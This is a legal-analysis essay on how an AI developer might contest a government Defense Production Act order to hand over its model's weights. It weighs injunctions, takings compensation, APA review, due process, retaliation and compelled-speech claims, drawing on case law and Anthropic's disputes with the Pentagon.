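Suppose on a Monday the Commerce Department orders a developer to deliver a copy of its best model's weights to a Navy laboratory by Friday evening. The department cites Title I and calls the document an allocation order, so the developer does not get the 15 working days it would have to answer an ordinary rated order. Its lawyers have until Friday to persuade a judge to block the order. After that, a court may award money, but it probably can't make the weights secret again.

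### Refusing the order

A developer that refuses to comply with the order keeps its weights secret while the courts decide. If prosecutors charge it, it can argue that Title I never authorized the order. But executives could go to prison if that argument failed, and few boards would ask them to take that risk while the law is unsettled.

The government could also sue instead of prosecuting. Section 706 of the DPA lets the president ask a district court for an injunction against anyone who is violating the Act or is about to. Once he shows this, the court "shall" grant one, and the government does not have to post a bond. But in *Hecht v. Bowles* (1944), a case about a Washington department store that had overcharged customers by mistake, the Supreme Court held that almost identical words in a wartime price-control law left judges their usual discretion to refuse an injunction. The developer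 could therefore put its objections to a judge before it handed anything over.

If the developer lost, it would have to obey the order. A judge can fine a company daily until it complies with an injunction, and can punish it for disobeying even if a higher court later overturns the injunction.

### Complying under protest

Rozenshtein thought a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. This works well when the government orders priority use, because the developer can start running the Navy's work on Friday, sue, and stop if it wins. If the government orders a copy of the weights, handing them over is itself the injury, so the developer needs the restraining order before Friday and should comply only if the judge refuses to grant one.

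A temporary restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it while considering a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. To get either one, the developer must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it.

Even courts that move quickly may rule too late. Anthropic got its preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued. In the other suit, it filed an emergency motion on March 11, and the court denied it on April 8, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A developer facing a Friday deadline would have to ask the court to rule based on a few pages of argument.

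The developer could make the request easier to grant by offering to deliver an encrypted copy on Friday and the key after the ruling. The Navy could then start work within minutes of a decision in its favor. If officials rejected the offer, they would have to explain why they could not wait two weeks.

The developer might also win in the trial court and then lose the benefit of the ruling during the appeal. In the steel case, a trial judge blocked Truman's seizure on April 30, 1952, but the appeals court suspended the judge's order the same day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2. The companies then got their mills back. If the Navy held a set of weights for five weeks, though, it could study them, retrain them and send copies to other agencies.

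### What delivery leaves for a court to do

Delivering the weights would not automatically end the lawsuit. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Internal Revenue Service obtained recordings while the church was still appealing the order to release them. The lower court dismissed the appeal as moot. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. A developer could ask for the same remedy, but it could not check that every copy was gone, and engineers who had worked with the weights would remember what they had learned.

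For this reason, courts often accept that losing a trade secret causes irreparable harm, but the government has a good reply if it plans to keep the weights on a classified network. In *Faiveley v. Wabtec* (2009), the Second Circuit refused to presume irreparable harm when a company uses a rival's secret without spreading it, because money may cover the loss. The developer would need evidence about who could access the Navy's copy and how easily it could leak. It could also cite *Youngstown*, where the Supreme Court accepted that the losses from seizing operating businesses would be difficult or impossible to measure.

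A constitutional claim makes irreparable harm easier to prove. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself. It also relied on evidence that the measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A developer therefore has a reason to add a free speech claim even if its argument about the statute is stronger.

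The balance of hardships may be the hardest part for a developer. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training off California, reasoning that the need for realistic training outweighed even irreparable harm to whales. The D.C. Circuit similarly gave heavy weight to an ongoing conflict when it refused Anthropic emergency relief. A developer could answer that, unlike the loss of a contract, the disclosure of its weights cannot be undone. It would have a better chance if the Navy could use the model through a hosted service in the meantime.

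### Injunction or compensation

The Takings Clause only requires payment. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, an owner with a claim worth more than $10,000 can sue the United States for that payment in the Court of Federal Claims, which sits in Washington and has no juries. As long as owners can sue there, other courts will not normally block an authorized taking.

The rule goes back partly to *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949). A company said that a federal agency had sold it surplus coal and then refused to deliver, and it asked a court to stop the agency from selling the coal to anyone else. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the government had not consented to it. The Court held that a judge can stop an official who exceeds his powers, but that an official who acts within them acts for the government, even if he breaks a contract. Congress has since consented to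 most suits that seek something other than money, but the distinction between authorized and unauthorized acts still matters in takings cases. In *Monsanto*, the Court relied on *Larson* when it refused to block an authorized taking of trade secrets.

In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), Rose Mary Knick challenged a Pennsylvania township's requirement that landowners open graveyards on their property, including a small one on her farm, to the public during the day. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that she could bring a takings claim in federal court as soon as the township took her property, without first seeking payment in state court. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts still have no basis to block a taking when the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation.

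The developer's remedy therefore depends on whether Title I authorizes the order. If it does, the developer must deliver the weights and sue for money. If it does not, the developer can seek an injunction but may have trouble claiming money for a copy officials have already taken. The Takings Clause applies to acts of the government, and the Supreme Court held in *Hooe v. United States* (1910) that an official's unauthorized use of private property does not bind the government to pay.

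Government lawyers could defend the order as authorized in one court and call it unauthorized in another. In *Youngstown*, they made a less aggressive argument, that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could recover full compensation if the seizure proved unlawful. The Supreme Court responded that its earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure.

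The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, has since eased this dilemma. It held in *Del-Rio Drilling v. United States* (1998) that an official can act unlawfully and still act with authority. Its most important application of that rule is *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US* (2024), in which landlords sought compensation for the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court had struck down the ban because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lacked statutory authority for it. According to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*, the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the landlords' case on the ground that an unauthorized ban could not be a taking.

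The Federal Circuit reversed. According to the ABA Journal, it held that an unlawful act can count as authorized if officials did it within the scope of their duties, as a good-faith attempt to carry out an act of Congress. On June 6, 2025, the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Duane Morris' *Landlords Can Pursue Takings Claims Against US Government* (2025).

Under *Darby*, a developer that delivered its weights could probably still seek compensation if a court later held that Title I does not cover them, because issuing Title I orders is part of the commerce secretary's job. The developer would have more trouble if Congress had expressly prohibited what the secretary did.

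The developer cannot easily seek an injunction and compensation at the same time. Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the developer has another suit pending over substantially the same facts. Filing the compensation claim first can avoid this bar, but there is no taking to sue over before Friday. The developer would normally have to finish its injunction case, including appeals, and then file for compensation within six years of the taking.

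### Claims that could stop the order

Four kinds of claim could support an injunction. Some of them suit a retraining order much better than an order for a bare copy.

| Claim | What a win would bring | Order for a copy | Order for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order exceeds the statute | The court blocks the order | Good fit | Good fit, since the government is demanding a new product |
| Due process | Notice and a hearing first | Good fit, since delivery is irreversible | Weaker, since work can stop if the developer wins |
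| Retaliation | The court blocks the order | Depends on officials' motive | Depends on officials' motive |
| Compelled speech | The court blocks the order | Poor fit | Plausible but unsettled |

### Action beyond the statute

The usual way to challenge a federal agency is under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside action that exceeds the agency's authority or that the agency has not reasonably explained. The DPA is only partly exempt from the APA, though the government might argue that the exemption is complete. Section 709 of the DPA exempts only "any regulation" issued under the DPA, and only from sections 551 through 559 of title 5, which cover agencies' own procedures, not from the rules on judicial review in sections 701 through 706. An order to one company is also not obviously a regulation. Before 1992, section 709 exempted all "functions exercised"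 under the DPA from nearly the whole APA, so Congress seems to have narrowed the exemption deliberately.

The developer could also argue under the APA that Commerce broke its own rules, for example by using an allocation order when there was no shortage. This might be the developer's easiest argument to win, because the judge would not have to decide how far Title I reaches. Commerce could respond by changing the rules and trying again.

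The government's better reply is that Congress gave the Title I powers to the president, who is not an agency under the APA. If he signed the order himself, the developer could not use the APA to challenge it. Some trial judges have applied the same rule to officials exercising powers the president delegated to them, so an APA challenge might be unavailable even if the commerce secretary signed the order.

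Without the APA, the developer would have to ask the court to stop an official who is acting ultra vires, meaning beyond his legal powers. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) left little room for such claims in *NRC v. Texas*, a challenge to a license for storing nuclear waste. It required a violation of a specific statutory prohibition, so a dispute about how far an agency's authority extends is not enough. The Court called such claims a "Hail Mary pass", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that the ruling could also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

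A developer challenging an order to deliver a copy of the weights would face a serious problem, because no clause of Title I specifically forbids such a transfer. The developer's best argument compares Title I with the requisition power that Congress put in Title II. An order for exclusive possession might violate section 101(b), which prohibits controlling general distribution without the required findings. But proving that violation could weaken a later claim for compensation, since *Darby* is less helpful to the developer when Congress has expressly prohibited the official's conduct.

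A constitutional challenge like the steel companies' in *Youngstown* may be hard for the developer to win. Truman claimed no statutory authority for his seizure, whereas the government would defend this order under the Defense Production Act. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a president who merely exceeds a statute has not necessarily violated the Constitution. Judge Lin cited *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim.

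### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give owners notice and a chance to object before taking their property. Courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for acting quickly. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified acting against Anthropic before hearing from it. But the D.C. Circuit accepted a later hearing under a statute that expressly allows officials to delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

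Title I has no such clause, but the government could cite *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), where the Supreme Court let wartime officials cut rents before holding a hearing because landlords could go to court later. That reasoning depends on the later hearing being adequate, and a developer can't recover secrecy the way a landlord can recover lost rent. The developer therefore has a good claim to be heard before Friday, though officials could hear its objections on Thursday and reissue the same order.

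### Retaliation

A developer might claim retaliation if its chief executive criticized the Pentagon on television and Commerce demanded its weights two days later, even though two rivals had models that were just as good. To win, the developer would have to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a serious step against it, and that the speech caused the step. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's opinion in Anthropic's case, which accepted the first two elements but not the third. The majority noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safeguards for years, yet the Pentagon had awarded it a contract and acted against it only when negotiations failed.

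Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. She stressed that officials had attacked the company's rhetoric and announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal. She also held that the measures went beyond managing contracts, so the government could not claim the extra latitude it has over its own contractors' speech. A Title I order is even more clearly an exercise of government power over a private company.

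The government would say it issued the order because the developer refused to sell. Hostile remarks alone may not overcome that explanation. Judge Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an executive order despite hostile talking points, because the government would have issued that order anyway. The developer's best evidence would therefore be the two equally good rivals, unless the Navy had a technical reason for choosing this model.

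Where the developer sues could also matter. Congress did not reserve Title I challenges for the D.C. Circuit, so a California company could file in California.

### Compelled speech

Rozenshtein suggests that if training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's guardrails could force the developer to express values it rejects. The record in Anthropic's case supports the premise that these decisions are editorial. The company trains Claude to follow a written constitution whose principles people chose, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described the training as teaching "a set of normative principles" that include respect for privacy and political freedom.

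The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a company expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. A developer could answer that its engineers make the choice earlier, during training. As with copyright, this argument is more convincing for the principles the engineers wrote than for the billions of numbers that training produced.

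The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring law schools to allow military recruiters on campus or lose federal funds. The Court reasoned that a school does not endorse the recruiters' message by letting them in. Officers on a classified network are similarly unlikely to mistake a retrained model's answers for the developer's opinions. The government could also argue that a model's refusal to select targets is a safety feature rather than a statement. That argument seems right for a targeting system, but an order to make a public chatbot defend the administration's policies would be much harder to justify.

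None of this helps a developer much if the government orders only a copy of the weights. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on his encryption software. A Ninth Circuit panel treated his source code as speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas, whereas object code gives instructions to a machine. The decision does not bind later courts, but comparing weights to object code is sensible, since people don't read weights to learn what the developer thinks. An order to deliver the weights also does not require the developer to change the model's output.

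### Deference and classified evidence

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so Commerce could not win just by showing that it is reasonable to count weights as "materials". Judges are much more likely to defer to the military's judgment about why the Navy needs a model and what harm a delay would cause. The government would therefore emphasize the threat, while the developer would focus on the wording of the statute.

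A court may want evidence even on security questions. Judge Lin noted that the government's whole rationale for acting against Anthropic was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite two 2021 cases in which a court stopped the Defense Department from designating the Chinese companies Luokung and Xiaomi as military companies, after finding its justification inadequate. They also cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

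The developer may not see the most important evidence. The government can give a judge classified statements that the company's lawyers are not allowed to read, such as an intelligence report that a rival military is about to deploy a similar model. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon would lose, but acknowledged that a classified record could change the outcome. Even a security clearance would not entitle the company to see particular evidence. The developer could ask for an unclassified summary, or urge the judge to give less weight to claims it had no chance to answer.

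The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case, which normally means neither side can use it. If the court cannot decide the case fairly without that evidence, it may dismiss the suit, which would leave the order in place.

### The threat as leverage

Officials may get what they want without issuing an order. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, not a win in court. He quoted Baker's observation that the "availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result through consultation. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work.

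A threat is harder to challenge than an order. The APA generally allows review only of final agency action, and a remark in a meeting is not final. A written demand with a deadline and a stated penalty might be enough for a constitutional claim, because courts sometimes let a company sue over a credible threat of enforcement. The developer would still have to decide whether to spend months in court while its customers and investors worried about the outcome.

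A developer that hands over its weights after an informal demand may lose its claims, because a court could treat the delivery as a voluntary transfer, leaving no order to block and no taking to compensate. A developer that intends to comply should therefore ask for a written order, or negotiate a contract that limits what the government may do with the weights.

Carrying out a threat is also risky for officials, because a court might rule that Title I does not cover model weights, and later administrations would then lose the same leverage. Hegseth's decision not to carry out his threat does not prove that he doubted his authority under the DPA. He may have held back because an order would have left the Pentagon depending on a supplier it was fighting in court.
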